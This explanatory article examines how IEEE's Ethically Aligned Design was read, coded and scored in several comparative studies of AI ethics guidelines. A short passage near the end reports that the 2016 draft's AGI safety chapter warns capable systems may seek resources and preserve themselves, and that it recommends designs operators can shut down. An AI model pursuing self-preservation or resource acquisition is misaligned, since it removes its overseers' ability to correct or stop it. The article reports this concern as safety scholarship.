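# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design in comparative studies of AI ethics guidelines

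## What is Ethically Aligned Design, and why was it hard to compare with other guidelines?

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) is a book-length document on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, which include robots such as driverless cars and software such as medical diagnosis programs. It came out in three editions between 2016 and 2019. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the world's largest technical professional organisation, and engineers know it best for its technical standards. When the last edition came out, it had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries and more than 1,900 standards. The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a program within IEEE's standards arm, produced EAD.

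Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups also published guidelines, which here means any document that sets out principles or recommendations for ethical AI, whatever its title. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) gathered 200 of them. Scholars compare these texts to find out whether they agree, and EAD appears in nearly every major comparison. Their findings about it differ, in large part because EAD is very long and changed a good deal from one edition to the next.

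### The three editions

IEEE launched the Global Initiative in April 2016 to get "beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding AI, according to its background note. The members were volunteers from engineering, law, philosophy, business and government. They worked in committees, each of which wrote the section of Ethically Aligned Design on its own subject.

Version 1 of Ethically Aligned Design appeared in December 2016, with contributions from more than a hundred people. Its eight sections covered general principles, embedding values in machines, design methods, the safety of very advanced AI, personal data, autonomous weapons, economic and humanitarian issues, and law. Together they raised over eighty "issues", which included complaints ("Ethics is not part of degree programs") and open questions ("Could a person have a personalized AI or algorithmic guardian?"). Under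 each issue, the committee listed "candidate recommendations", so named because the members were still debating them. IEEE published the document as a request for comment and received more than two hundred pages from the public. Many comments called the text rather "Western", which IEEE conceded, since the first hundred members had come largely from North America and the European Union.

Version 2 followed in December 2017, with over 120 issues and recommendations. The initiative had grown to more than 250 people by then, with new members from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil and elsewhere. They revised the eight sections and added five more, on classical ethics, well-being, policy, mixed reality and affective computing (systems that detect, simulate or influence emotion). Version 2 was still a draft, and IEEE warned that committee members might not yet agree with everything in their own section.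 It drew another three hundred pages of comments.

The final text, published in 2019, is called the "first edition", although it is the third version to appear. It has 291 numbered pages, and the initiative credits more than a thousand participants. The earlier "candidate recommendations" became recommendations after a round of vetting. Most chapters still match a committee, although in 2017 IEEE had thought it "very likely" that the final version would be organized by themes or principles instead.

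The first edition leaves out chapters from three committees, "for timing reasons" according to IEEE. Their subjects were autonomous weapons, extended reality (previously called mixed reality), and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Two of these subjects had been in the document since version 1. The first edition therefore lacks some of the material in version 2, and a scholar looking for a chapter on weapons will find it only in the two drafts.

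EAD's official standing is also a little unusual. The Board of Governors of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed the first edition and offered it to governments, businesses and the public "for consideration and guidance", but the same volume has a notice that its views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's policy. IEEE wrote that version 2 was neither a code of conduct nor a position statement and, in capital letters, that it was not an IEEE standard.

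In 2019 IEEE expected to publish further editions of *Ethically Aligned Design (EAD)*, but as of December 2026 it lists none. Its EAD page collects posts on the subject, including a tenth-anniversary piece and a series on the standards that grew out of the project. One of these standards, IEEE 7000, describes how engineers can take ethical values into account while designing a system. The initiative continues as Global Initiative 2.0, for which IEEE has announced a report on AI governance and exploratory work on standards for generative AI.

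### The General Principles

Each edition has a short chapter of General Principles, meant to apply to every kind of system. A hurried reader is likely to mistake this chapter for the whole of EAD. The table shows the principles of the three editions side by side, with related ones on the same row. Their order in the table differs slightly from their order in each edition.

| Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First edition (2019) |
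|---|---|---|
| Human Benefit | Human Rights | Human Rights |
| – | Well-being | Well-being |
| – | – | Data Agency |
| – | – | Effectiveness |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |
| Education and Awareness | Awareness of misuse | Awareness of Misuse |
| – | – | Competence |

The list of principles doubled in length in a little over two years, and the names differed even within a single version. The first principle is "Human Benefit" in IEEE's *General Principles*, a chapter of version 1, but "Principle of Human Rights" in that version's executive summary.

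The first edition gives each principle a sentence of its own:

- **Human Rights:** the makers and operators of a system must respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
- **Well-being:** creators should treat increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion for development".
- **Data Agency:** people should have the ability to access their data and share it securely, so that they keep control over their identity.
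- **Effectiveness:** creators and operators should provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
- **Transparency:** "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." (A/IS is IEEE's abbreviation for autonomous and intelligent systems.)
- **Accountability:** a system should provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made".
- **Awareness of Misuse:** creators must guard against all potential misuses and risks of a system in operation.
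- **Competence:** creators must specify the knowledge and skill that safe and effective operation takes, and operators must adhere to it.

Some principles kept their names but changed in meaning from version 2 to the first edition. In version 2's summary, accountability meant that designers and operators should be "responsible and accountable". The corresponding sentence in the first edition is about reasons for decisions, and a reader who saw it without its heading might well classify it as transparency. In version 2, the human rights principle was only that systems should not infringe those rights. The first edition adds a duty to promote them.

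### The rest of the document

The General Principles chapter takes up 19 of the first edition's 291 pages. There are ten other chapters. The opening one, "From Principles to Practice", explains how the parts fit together, and the other nine cover classical ethics, well-being, affective computing, personal data and individual agency, methods for ethical research and design, sustainable development, embedding values into systems, policy, and law. The law chapter is 71 pages long, nearly a quarter of the book.

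IEEE connected the principles to the rest of the document with an index that maps each one to several chapters. It suggested that readers pick out the issues and recommendations relevant to their own product and use them as a simple impact assessment. The first edition is therefore partly a reference book, and a designer of emotion-sensing toys would use quite different pages from a legislator.

A typical company list, by contrast, might have six or seven headings on one web page, such as fairness, safety and privacy, with a sentence or two under each. A scholar can read it in five minutes and have little doubt about what its principles are, since the page contains nothing else and the headings more or less summarize the text under them.

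Headings in EAD often don't reflect everything in the text beneath them, even within the General Principles chapter. In version 1, the text under "Human Benefit" also requires that systems be verifiably safe and secure throughout their working life, and that the cause of any harm always be traceable. In the first edition, the two pages under "Human Rights" include recommendations on privacy and on keeping systems subordinate to human judgment and control. Neither privacy nor human control has its own heading among the eight principles.

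Version 1 discusses transparency in detail, whereas a company's list of principles would usually include only the word and perhaps a sentence of explanation. The committee identified five groups that want transparency for different reasons: users, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and the wider public. It recommended new standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. For example, a care robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that button", and investigators could have a store of sensor data like an aircraft's black box.

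### How a comparative study works

The four best-known comparisons of AI ethics guidelines were published in 2019 and 2020 by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, by Anna Jobin and colleagues, and by Thilo Hagendorff. Such studies have four steps, and each requires researchers to make a choice that affects long documents more than short ones.

Researchers comparing guidelines first decide which texts to include. They may want every text they can find or only the prominent ones, and they need rules on language, date and type of author. EAD is hard to classify under such rules. Its full 2019 title doesn't contain "AI", "guidelines" or "principles", and IEEE explained that it avoided "AI" where possible because it considered the term vague. Its publisher is a professional association, which is not obviously a company, a public body or a campaign group. EAD and other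 guidelines may also not be independent of each other. According to IEEE, the European Commission's expert group on AI named EAD as a major source of inspiration for its own draft guidelines. If a sample includes both texts and they agree, some of that agreement may exist because the expert group drew on EAD.

Next the researchers decide which text to read. There is little to decide for a one-page list, but for EAD they must pick an edition and choose whether to read the executive summary, the General Principles or everything. A team that finished its reading in 2018 could only have used a draft. Someone who read only the General Principles chapter of version 1 would find no discussion of algorithmic bias, although the section on embedding values lists as an issue that systems can have built-in biases "that disadvantage members of certain groups".

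Then comes coding, the assignment of passages to categories so that documents can be counted and compared. Some researchers fix their categories beforehand. Others draw them from the documents as they read, merging labels that seem to mean the same. Either way the result depends on where they put the boundaries. Suppose a guideline contained this sentence, invented for the purpose:

> A hospital must tell patients when software has helped to choose their treatment, and must name a doctor who can overrule it.

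Three teams can code the sentence differently without any of them misreading it. The first uses four broad categories: transparency, fairness, safety and human control. It ticks transparency for the duty to tell patients and human control for the doctor's role, so the sentence covers 50 percent of its categories. The second team has twenty narrow categories, including notification, human review and named responsibility. It ticks those three, or 15 percent, so it finds more in the sentence but reports lower coverage. The third team uses the first team's categories but reserves "transparency" for explanations of how a system reached its result. Telling patients that software was involved doesn't explain its result, so this team ticks only human control.

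The last step is to count, and the simplest method is to give a document a tick for a category if the topic occurs in it at all. A single sentence then counts as much as a 71-page chapter, and a long text has many more chances to collect ticks than a short one. If the team counts only headings or stated principles, length matters much less, but a document with unusual headings scores poorly. A tick also doesn't record what the word means in each document. Scholars speak of convergence when different guidelines name the same principles, even though "accountability" can mean legal liability in one text and a printout of reasons in another.

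When researchers draw their categories from the guidelines in their sample, they usually keep a category because several guidelines share it. They tend to put a topic that only one document covers into a broader category or drop it, however long the discussion. Most company lists lose little this way because they have few such topics. But the first edition of EAD has a 20-page chapter on affective computing, and a study built around shared principles may have no category for it.

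## How well do EAD's General Principles fit shared sets of principles?

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, sorted six guidelines under five shared principles. EAD matched three of the five, fewer than any other document, and justice was one of the two it lacked. Yet Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 36 guidelines under eight themes and found that fairness was the only theme present in every document, including EAD. Both teams considered only EAD's principles, but they used different editions and read different amounts of text.

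### Six documents and five principles

Floridi and Cowls thought there were already too many lists of AI principles. Similar lists were redundant, and the differences between others let organisations choose whichever suited them. They called this a "market for principles". They wanted to know whether the best-known lists had enough in common to form a single framework.

To qualify, a document had to be no more than three years old and deal with AI's impact on society as a whole, so guidelines for one industry were out. It also had to come from a reputable organisation of at least national scope that brought different stakeholders together. Six documents made it into the sample:

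| Document | Publisher | Marks out of five | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | 5 | – |
| Montreal Declaration | University of Montreal | 5 | – |
| EAD version 2, General Principles | IEEE | 3 | Autonomy, justice |
| Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | 5 | – |
| *AI in the UK*, principles for an AI code | House of Lords AI committee | 5 | – |
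| Tenets | Partnership on AI | 4 | Autonomy |

A mark means that the authors found the shared principle in the document. Four of the five principles are standard in bioethics, and the authors added the last one themselves:

- **Beneficence:** AI should do good, for people and for the planet.
- **Non-maleficence:** AI should not do harm, for instance by invading privacy.
- **Autonomy:** people should keep the power to decide, including the power to decide what to delegate to a machine.
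- **Justice:** AI should spread its benefits widely and not discriminate unfairly.
- **Explicability:** people should be able to find out how a system works (intelligibility) and who answers for it (accountability).

The six lists contained 47 principles, and Floridi and Cowls report that their five principles cover all of them. Asilomar supplied 18 of the 47, even after Floridi and Cowls dropped five principles on research practice. IEEE supplied five, and the Partnership supplied only three because most of its eight tenets were goals for the organisation itself.

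The six documents earned 27 of 30 possible marks. EAD accounts for two of the three missing marks and is the only document without one for justice. Hagendorff's count, by contrast, put EAD at the top of his sample. EAD's short list of principles can't fully explain its missing marks. The House of Lords committee also had five principles and got all five marks, and the Partnership got four marks with three principles, so at least one of its principles must have earned more than one mark.

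### Where IEEE's five principles went

The article has no list that assigns each of the 47 principles to one of the five. But it quotes IEEE under three headings, which matches the three marks, and from those quotations one can place all but one of version 2's principles:

| IEEE principle (version 2) | Shared principle |
|---|---|
| Human Rights | Not stated |
| Well-being | Beneficence |
| Accountability | Explicability |
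| Transparency | Explicability |
| Awareness of misuse | Non-maleficence |

The paper places two of IEEE's principles, transparency and accountability, under explicability, which it calls "the crucial missing piece of the AI ethics jigsaw". IEEE's is the only list in the sample for which it quotes both terms. EAD therefore matches explicability, the addition the paper emphasizes most, as well as any other list does, but it gets only one mark for the two principles. If the paper had kept them separate, as Fjeld and colleagues did, IEEE would have had four marks out of six.

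The mark for non-maleficence rests on IEEE's call to "avoid misuse". The article's discussion of harm is mainly about privacy, which it reports as a principle in five of the six lists. It doesn't name the exception, but this is almost certainly IEEE, because none of version 2's five principles is about privacy, though human rights could perhaps be stretched to cover it.

Human rights is also the principle that the article never assigns to one of the five. If the five capture all 47 principles, human rights must fall under one of them, and it can't be autonomy or justice because IEEE is marked only for the other three. Non-maleficence is the most likely, since Version 2 required only that systems not infringe human rights, and not infringing a right is a way of avoiding harm. Beneficence is also possible because the article includes human dignity under it.

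Either choice is reasonable, but both leave out a good deal of what the principle covers. Human rights law protects people's freedom to run their own lives and forbids discrimination, so a principle that requires respect for it covers much of autonomy and justice by reference. If Floridi and Cowls had marked it under both, IEEE would have had a full score, so its last place depends on how they treated a single principle. Their claim about the 47 principles holds in the sense that each fits in some category, though one as broad as human rights doesn't fit entirely in any of them.

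The stricter reading has some support. The authors write that autonomy is "explicitly stated" in four of the six documents, and a general commitment to human rights doesn't state it explicitly. If such a commitment counted, a guideline consisting of the words "respect human rights" might earn nearly every mark in the table, and readers would then learn very little from it.

But they don't seem to have been equally strict with every set of principles. The House of Lords committee got its mark for autonomy for a principle that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings", which is at least as much about harm as about people's power to decide. The Partnership has a mark for justice, although the article quotes nothing from it under that heading. That mark may come from its aim to "benefit and empower as many people as possible", which the article quotes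 under beneficence. If so, they counted that tenet towards two marks, but IEEE's human rights principle towards at most one.

### Autonomy and justice in the longer text

The article cites only page 6 of version 2 for IEEE's principles. A one-page list would be enough to produce its results, though the citation doesn't rule out wider reading. The full chapter of General Principles contains more, and the first edition shows how much difference the extra material makes.

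Autonomy is easy to find in the General Principles, and a reader would probably credit IEEE with including it. Human Rights has the line about human judgment and control. Under Competence, IEEE wants operators to know when to question a system and when to overrule it, and it asks creators to make overriding possible. Floridi and Cowls illustrate autonomy with nearly the same idea, a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and take back the controls. Data Agency, new in the first edition, also supports autonomy.

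Justice is harder to match because none of the eight principles is about fairness. In the text on the principles, "discrimination" occurs only in the titles of United Nations conventions, and "bias" occurs only twice. One of those mentions is about the bias that "can plague human decision-making", which algorithms might help to avoid. The chapter mentions minors, people who cannot give informed consent and "vulnerable users", but these passages are about their data and people who might exploit them.

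IEEE is much clearer about justice a few pages earlier, in the chapter that introduces the book, where it says that advances should serve "all people, rather than benefiting solely small groups, a single nation, or a corporation". Asilomar got its mark for justice with "shared benefit" and "shared prosperity", so this sentence ought to earn one too, but it is part of the book's three "pillars" and not the General Principles. By the standards applied to the other documents, the first edition would get about four marks for its General Principles alone and five for the whole book.

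Floridi and Cowls could not have used that edition for their original analysis, which dates from 2018. Their article came out in 2019, the same year as the first edition, but in a footnote they still describe the new version of EAD as forthcoming. They did add a 2019 document from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to their table.

The marks were meant to show that six lists overlapped enough for a synthesis, not to grade each list. For that purpose, 27 out of 30 is a good result wherever the gaps are.

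### The people behind the framework

The five principles first appeared a year earlier in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), with the same six documents and 47 principles. AI4People was a European forum on the social impact of AI. Floridi chaired its scientific committee and Cowls was its rapporteur.

That article has 13 authors, three of whom had senior roles in the IEEE initiative. The first edition of EAD lists Raja Chatila as chair of the initiative's executive committee, and Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi as members. Chatila and Rossi also each co-chaired a committee that wrote a chapter. The institute Dignum directed reported that she had contributed to the initiative (Delft Design for Values, 2017), so her involvement goes back at least to version 2.

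Chatila, Dignum and Rossi, who helped to lead EAD, also co-authored the framework that it fits worst. If anything, this counts against a suspicion that the framework's authors favoured their own documents. It doesn't show that the three agreed with IEEE's marks in the table, because the table is in the 2019 article, which Floridi and Cowls wrote alone.

The links matter more for three later documents at the bottom of that table, all with five marks out of five. One is the AI4People framework itself, so its full score is unsurprising. Another is the set of guidelines by the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which Floridi was a member. According to Floridi and Cowls, these guidelines largely adopted the framework and then influenced the third document, the OECD's. Floridi and Cowls disclose these links, but the three full scores are still mostly evidence of the framework's influence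 and can't independently show that these five principles are the right ones to measure EAD against.

### Eight themes instead of five principles

Fjeld and her colleagues, most of them at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, chose 36 documents for variety and influence and built their categories from the documents themselves. They also arrived at 47 principles, but the match is a coincidence. The earlier study counted every item on six lists, so a transparency principle that appeared on two lists was counted twice. The Harvard team counted each category once, even if it appeared in dozens of documents.

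The team grouped these categories into eight themes. The table shows the share of documents in which the team found each theme, along with text from the first edition of EAD that seems to fit. The EAD passages are illustrative and do not come from the team's coding.

| Theme | Share of documents | Matching text in EAD's General Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | No principle of its own; attention to users' diverse cultural norms |
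| Privacy | 97% | People decide who may process their data, and for what purpose |
| Accountability | 97% | Registers show who is legally responsible for a system |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | It is possible to discover how and why a system made a decision |
| Safety and security | 81% | Systems have safeguards against incompetent operation, such as a shut-down |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | Creators anticipate misuse and design against it |
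| Human control of technology | 69% | Operators can override a system |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | Well-being is a primary criterion of success |

EAD has an entry in every row, compared with three marks out of five in the earlier study. One reason for the difference is the amount of text. When principles were part of a longer document, Fjeld and colleagues coded only the pages that stated them. This rule excluded more than 270 pages of EAD's first edition, including the whole law chapter, but it left 19 pages, far more than the single page cited in the earlier study. The team's notes refer mainly to pages 19 to 30, which are in the General Principles chapter.

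They used EAD largely as a source of concrete proposals. On control over data, for instance, they cited its idea of an online agent, software that a person owns and controls. The agent would decide case by case who may process which of that person's data and for what purpose. IEEE recommends looking at whether existing forms of guardianship would work for minors and people with diminished capacity. EAD was probably the only document in Floridi and Cowls's sample without a privacy principle. Two years later it was used as an example of how to put privacy into practice. The main change in between was that IEEE added Data Agency.

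The team's other examples are about oversight. IEEE wants governance frameworks, including regulatory bodies, to make sure that the use of these systems doesn't infringe human rights, dignity or privacy. Fjeld and colleagues cite this as an example of a monitoring body. They also cite EAD on human rights impact assessments, where it recommends including human rights in a system's ethical risk assessment, and on standards of verification, where it recommends that agencies certifying a system be able to see its algorithms and how they were verified.

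### Why EAD counts under fairness here

A score of 100 percent means that the team found fairness in every document, including EAD, although no edition of EAD has a fairness principle. This is possible because the theme combines several of the 47 categories, among them non-discrimination, representative data, equality and inclusiveness in design, and a document needs only one of them to count.

A few passages in EAD's chapter could qualify. Under Accountability, IEEE recommends that designers take into account "the diversity of existing cultural norms" among users, and that civil society and users help establish norms where a technology is too new to have any. Both recommendations are easy to classify as inclusiveness in design, and a coder might also accept the conventions against discrimination under Human Rights.

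Floridi and Cowls's idea of justice was hardly narrower, since it covered biased data, shared prosperity and even the defence of social insurance. The decisive difference is probably in the texts. The five short principles of version 2 contain nothing on fairness unless one counts human rights, whereas a 19-page chapter is more likely to contain a sentence that fits.

This is a reason to be a little careful with the 100 percent, the most striking number in the Harvard study. It suggests that fairness is the one thing everybody agrees on, but it includes EAD, which does not list fairness among its eight principles. For EAD, the figure shows only that the theme comes up. The other 35 documents may well have much stronger statements about fairness.

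### A mixture of editions

Some of the Harvard team's quotations don't come from the pages they cite. One note quotes EAD on police officers who give safety lectures in schools and labels the passage "Principle 5". The first edition has a similar passage on page 31, but it is worded differently and belongs to Principle 7, Awareness of Misuse. Misuse was the fifth principle in version 2, so the quotation probably comes from that draft. Another note cites the first edition's accountability pages for a quotation about trust that isn't there.

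These are small errors in a study of 36 documents. They don't affect the privacy examples, because the online agent comes under a principle found only in the first edition, but they make it unclear which edition the team used to code the other themes.

### What counts as a theme

The eight themes also depended on what was common in the sample. People often asked the Harvard team why sustainability wasn't more prominent, and the team answered that it had found too little related material to make it a theme. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* quotes this answer and objects to treating the most frequent principles as the core of the subject, since important ones may not yet be mainstream or generally accepted.

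EAD is a fair example of the problem. The opening page of its General Principles chapter puts benefits to people and the natural environment ahead of commercial considerations, and the book has a 29-page chapter on sustainable development. The rule about pages excluded that chapter, and there was no separate theme for its subject anyway.

Fjeld and colleagues warn that broader coverage does not necessarily make a document better. An organisation may have good reasons to concentrate on a few subjects it knows well. IEEE's members are mostly engineers, and two of the three principles it added in 2019 were Effectiveness and Competence, neither of which would have counted as covering justice.

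## What did Jobin et al. and Hagendorff find when they counted?

EAD looks far more comprehensive in two other studies than in Floridi and Cowls's, where it matched three of the five shared principles. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found eleven principles in 84 guidelines and cited version 2 of EAD under eight of them. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) checked 22 guidelines for 22 issues and found 18 in EAD's first edition, the most for any document. Both studies counted two editions of EAD as separate documents.

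### Eleven principles in 84 guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena wanted to know whether organisations around the world were coming to agree on AI ethics, so they tried to find every relevant guideline. They found 27 through four web pages that collect links to such documents, 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and another 17 through references in the documents they already had. They found the last 12 while watching for new publications until 23 April 2019. A document had to come from an institution, take an ethical stance and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Its title or description also had to refer to AI or something closely related, so EAD qualified with its term "autonomous and intelligent systems".

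One researcher then tagged all the relevant text, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 were about ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into 13 categories, then merged two of them with others, leaving 11.

Five of the eleven principles appear in more than half of the guidelines: transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Jobin et al. see an emerging convergence on these five, but no principle appears in all 84 documents. Even the principle of justice and fairness, which Fjeld and colleagues found in every document they read, appears in only 68.

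Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines sharing a principle still differ in how they interpret it, why they consider it important, which issues and people they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. Autonomy can mean the freedom to flourish or freedom from surveillance. Most guidelines present transparency as a way to prevent harm, but some support it for legal reasons or to build trust. Version 2 of EAD is one of two guidelines cited for making designers responsible for what AI does, while others name developers, "institutions" or "industry". Data protection offices tend to recommend audits, while companies tend to prefer technical solutions.

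### Where they cite EAD

The article's table of principles gives totals without naming the documents behind them. But the text cites guidelines by number, so readers can look up the two editions of EAD, which are references 44 and 90 in the preprint and 61 and 107 in the journal version. The journal's reference list mislabels number 107 as "Version 1". That entry is dated 2019, and the article's list of documents has it as the first edition.

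| Principle | Guidelines (of 84) | Topics with a citation to version 2 | Topics with a citation to the first edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Automated decisions, audits | – |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Discrimination, access to data | Access to data |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Six kinds of harm, legal liability | Safety and security |
| Responsibility | 60 | Designers' responsibility | – |
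| Privacy | 47 | Privacy as a value | – |
| Beneficence | 41 | Benefit to humanity, human values, well-being metrics | Flourishing, the environment, well-being metrics |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Informed consent | Control over one's own information |
| Trust | 28 | – | – |
| Sustainability | 14 | Sustainable systems | Sustainable systems |
| Dignity | 13 | – | – |
| Solidarity | 6 | – | – |

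Floridi and Cowls also read version 2 but did not mark it as covering justice or autonomy, whereas Jobin and colleagues cite it under both. The most likely reason is that Jobin and colleagues used more of the text, because the five short principles of version 2 do not mention discrimination or informed consent.

The empty cells are harder to interpret. The first edition has principles called Transparency and Accountability and a chapter on personal data, yet the authors don't cite it under transparency, responsibility or privacy. Their citations must therefore be incomplete. In the journal version, the passage on transparency cites 49 guidelines, but the table counts 73. At least 24 guidelines therefore counted towards transparency without being cited there, and the first edition was very probably one of them.

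Jobin et al. also cite neither edition for dignity, although the text under EAD's first principle mentions it and IEEE makes honouring "our inalienable fundamental rights and dignity" a goal in the first edition's introduction. They counted 13 guidelines for dignity but cite only 11. The two uncited guidelines could be the two editions of EAD, though nothing in the article confirms this. In the same introduction, IEEE hopes for more trust between people and technology, but Jobin et al. cite neither edition for trust. For solidarity, however, they cite all six guidelines they counted, and neither edition is among them, so they can't have counted either.

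One can also guess which pages of EAD the citations come from. Jobin and colleagues cite version 2 for six harms: discrimination, loss of privacy, loss of skills, economic damage, damage to infrastructure and harm to long-term social well-being. The first edition's executive summary lists the same six in one sentence, so the citations to version 2 probably come from an earlier form of that sentence. Everything Jobin and colleagues cite the first edition for also appears in its five opening pages, including the phrase "sustainable systems".

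This doesn't prove that they stopped reading at the summary, since a summary should cover a book's main points. But their method did allow them to include only part of a document, and stopping there would explain why they don't cite version 2 on military uses of AI, even though it has a whole chapter on autonomous weapons.

### One project, two documents

Counting EAD twice makes almost no difference to the totals, because one document in 84 is about one percentage point. The two editions also differ so much that there is some reason to count them separately.

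Counting both editions of EAD matters more for rare topics. Jobin and colleagues report that guidelines propose "new metrics and measurements for human well-being" as a way to promote good, and cite two documents for this, both of them editions of EAD. A reader who doesn't check the references will probably assume that two organisations had the idea rather than one.

The article's discussion also uses EAD as an example of standardization. The authors want guidelines to become more consistent across countries without erasing cultural differences, and they write that in technology governance this usually happens through standards. EAD isn't a standard, but standards were one of its purposes from the start. When version 1 came out in December 2016, IEEE had already approved three standards projects from the initiative, on ethical design processes, transparency and data privacy. In the journal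 version, the authors add that such standards may influence policy more than they influence individual engineers.

### Hagendorff's 22 issues

Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, wanted a smaller sample of major guidelines. He searched six databases and search engines, followed references, and checked his results against a public inventory of guidelines. He left out documents more than five years old, most documents about a single country, and texts on narrower subjects such as robotics. He also left out corporate policies, except for some well-known ones, among which he names EAD.

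Hagendorff refers to IEEE's "first and second version", which is confusing because he used version 1 and the first edition. His sample doesn't include version 2.

Hagendorff's table has a row for each of 22 issues, from privacy to the protection of whistleblowers. A guideline gets a mark if it explicitly discusses the issue in at least one paragraph. Isolated mentions don't count, except in guidelines so short that they consist of nothing else. Privacy and fairness lead with 18 marks each, and accountability has 17. Hagendorff points out that engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes for these issues.

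Version 1 of EAD covers 14 issues in about 41,000 words, and the first edition covers 18 in about 108,000. No other guideline has more than 14. Hagendorff's preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), with 21 guidelines, gives EAD the same two scores. Its table shows where the editions differ, and two issues that both lack:

| Issue | Version 1 | First edition |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight, control, auditing | – | Yes |
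| Explainability | – | Yes |
| Solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion | – | Yes |
| Human autonomy | – | Yes |
| Protection of whistleblowers | – | Yes |
| Dual use, military, AI arms race | Yes | – |
| Diversity in the field of AI | – | – |
| Hidden costs, such as energy and low-paid labelling work | – | – |

Ethically Aligned Design has no mark for hidden costs, although it has a chapter on sustainable development. Hagendorff distinguishes between using AI to make society more sustainable, which many guidelines recommend, and the damage that AI itself does through mining, electronic waste and energy use. IEEE's summary of the chapter describes how AI systems could help.

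Some of version 1's gaps are debatable. Its committee on weapons recommended "meaningful human control" of weapons systems, with audit trails to ensure it. One paragraph is enough to earn a mark, so this seems to qualify as human oversight. IEEE also asks institutions to let researchers raise safety concerns "without fear of retribution", which is at least close to protecting whistleblowers. The case for autonomy is weaker, but the chapter on personal data calls for a future "where people control their sense of self". A more generous reader might have given version 1 about 16 or 17 marks, which would make the improvement between editions look much smaller.

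Version 1 of EAD has 14 marks, only one more than the Beijing AI Principles, though it is more than fifty times as long as that 766-word document. The exception for short guidelines partly explains this, since a phrase in the Beijing document could earn a mark that took a paragraph in EAD. Hagendorff says he did not select documents for their depth of detail, and his scores don't measure it either.

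The number of categories also matters. *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, a later study of how AI policies differ between sectors, notes that Hagendorff covers a wider range of terms than other studies, despite a smaller sample. For instance, he has separate categories for certification and whistleblowers, which Jobin and colleagues do not. Documents that address many subjects, most clearly EAD, match more categories as a result.

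### Cultural differences and the industry average

Two rows of Hagendorff's table show how much the treatment of EAD can affect a result. One is "cultural differences in the ethically aligned design of AI systems", which has two marks, both for EAD. The category's name includes EAD's title, so Hagendorff probably took the issue from EAD. IEEE was the only organisation in the sample to raise it, although two marks out of 22 suggest a minority interest shared by a couple of organisations.

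The other is the row for affiliation, where Hagendorff classes both editions as "industry". He reports that industry guidelines cover 9.1 issues on average, against 10.8 for guidelines from science. The industry figure is the average of eight documents:

| Industry guideline | Issues |
|---|---|
| EAD, first edition | 18 |
| EAD, version 1 | 14 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | 9 |
| Partnership on AI | 8 |
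| Microsoft | 6 |
| DeepMind | 6 |
| Google | 6 |
| IBM | 6 |

The eight scores total 73, an average of 9.1. Without EAD, the remaining six documents total 41, an average of 6.8, and the gap between industry and science widens from 1.7 issues to 4.

Hagendorff groups IEEE with companies, which is an awkward fit. Corrêa and colleagues describe it as a professional association when they summarise Jobin's sample. The label "non-profit", which Hagendorff used for OpenAI, would have suited IEEE better. It would also have strengthened his broader point, because company guidelines look much thinner without EAD.

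### The chapter on general intelligence

Hagendorff also writes that the guidelines don't discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for future AI with very broad abilities. He put this more strongly in the preprint, where he called the lack of any discussion of malevolent AGI or existential threats the "most striking" omission. He suggested that most guidelines were written by people with computer science backgrounds, who tend to find the idea absurd.

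This is wrong about version 1, which is in Hagendorff's sample and has a seven-page chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. IEEE warns there that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that such systems may by default try to acquire resources and preserve themselves. The committee recommends building systems that let their operators shut them down and modify them, and setting up review boards for projects that aim at very capable AI. The chapter also counts against his explanation, because an association of engineers published it.

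Hagendorff may have overlooked the chapter. His table has no row for AGI, so he could only have marked the chapter for another topic, such as safety. He also gave no mark for its sentence about raising concerns without fear of retribution.

His statement is much closer to the truth for the first edition, which has neither this chapter nor the 12-page one on autonomous weapons. The loss of the weapons chapter probably also explains why the first edition has no mark for military uses. But both chapters were left out because of timing, and IEEE wrote that they might still appear in EAD or elsewhere after review, so their absence is weak evidence of what IEEE's engineers thought of either subject.

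### Do guidelines change anything?

After the table, Hagendorff turns to his main question, whether guidelines affect what people in AI do. His short answer is "No, most often not." He argues that nobody enforces them and that companies under pressure to be fast and profitable can ignore them with few consequences. Some companies benefit from publishing them, because a show of self-regulation may persuade lawmakers that no new laws are necessary.

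Hagendorff's most direct evidence is a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make ethical decisions about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others did not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who saw the code and those who did not.

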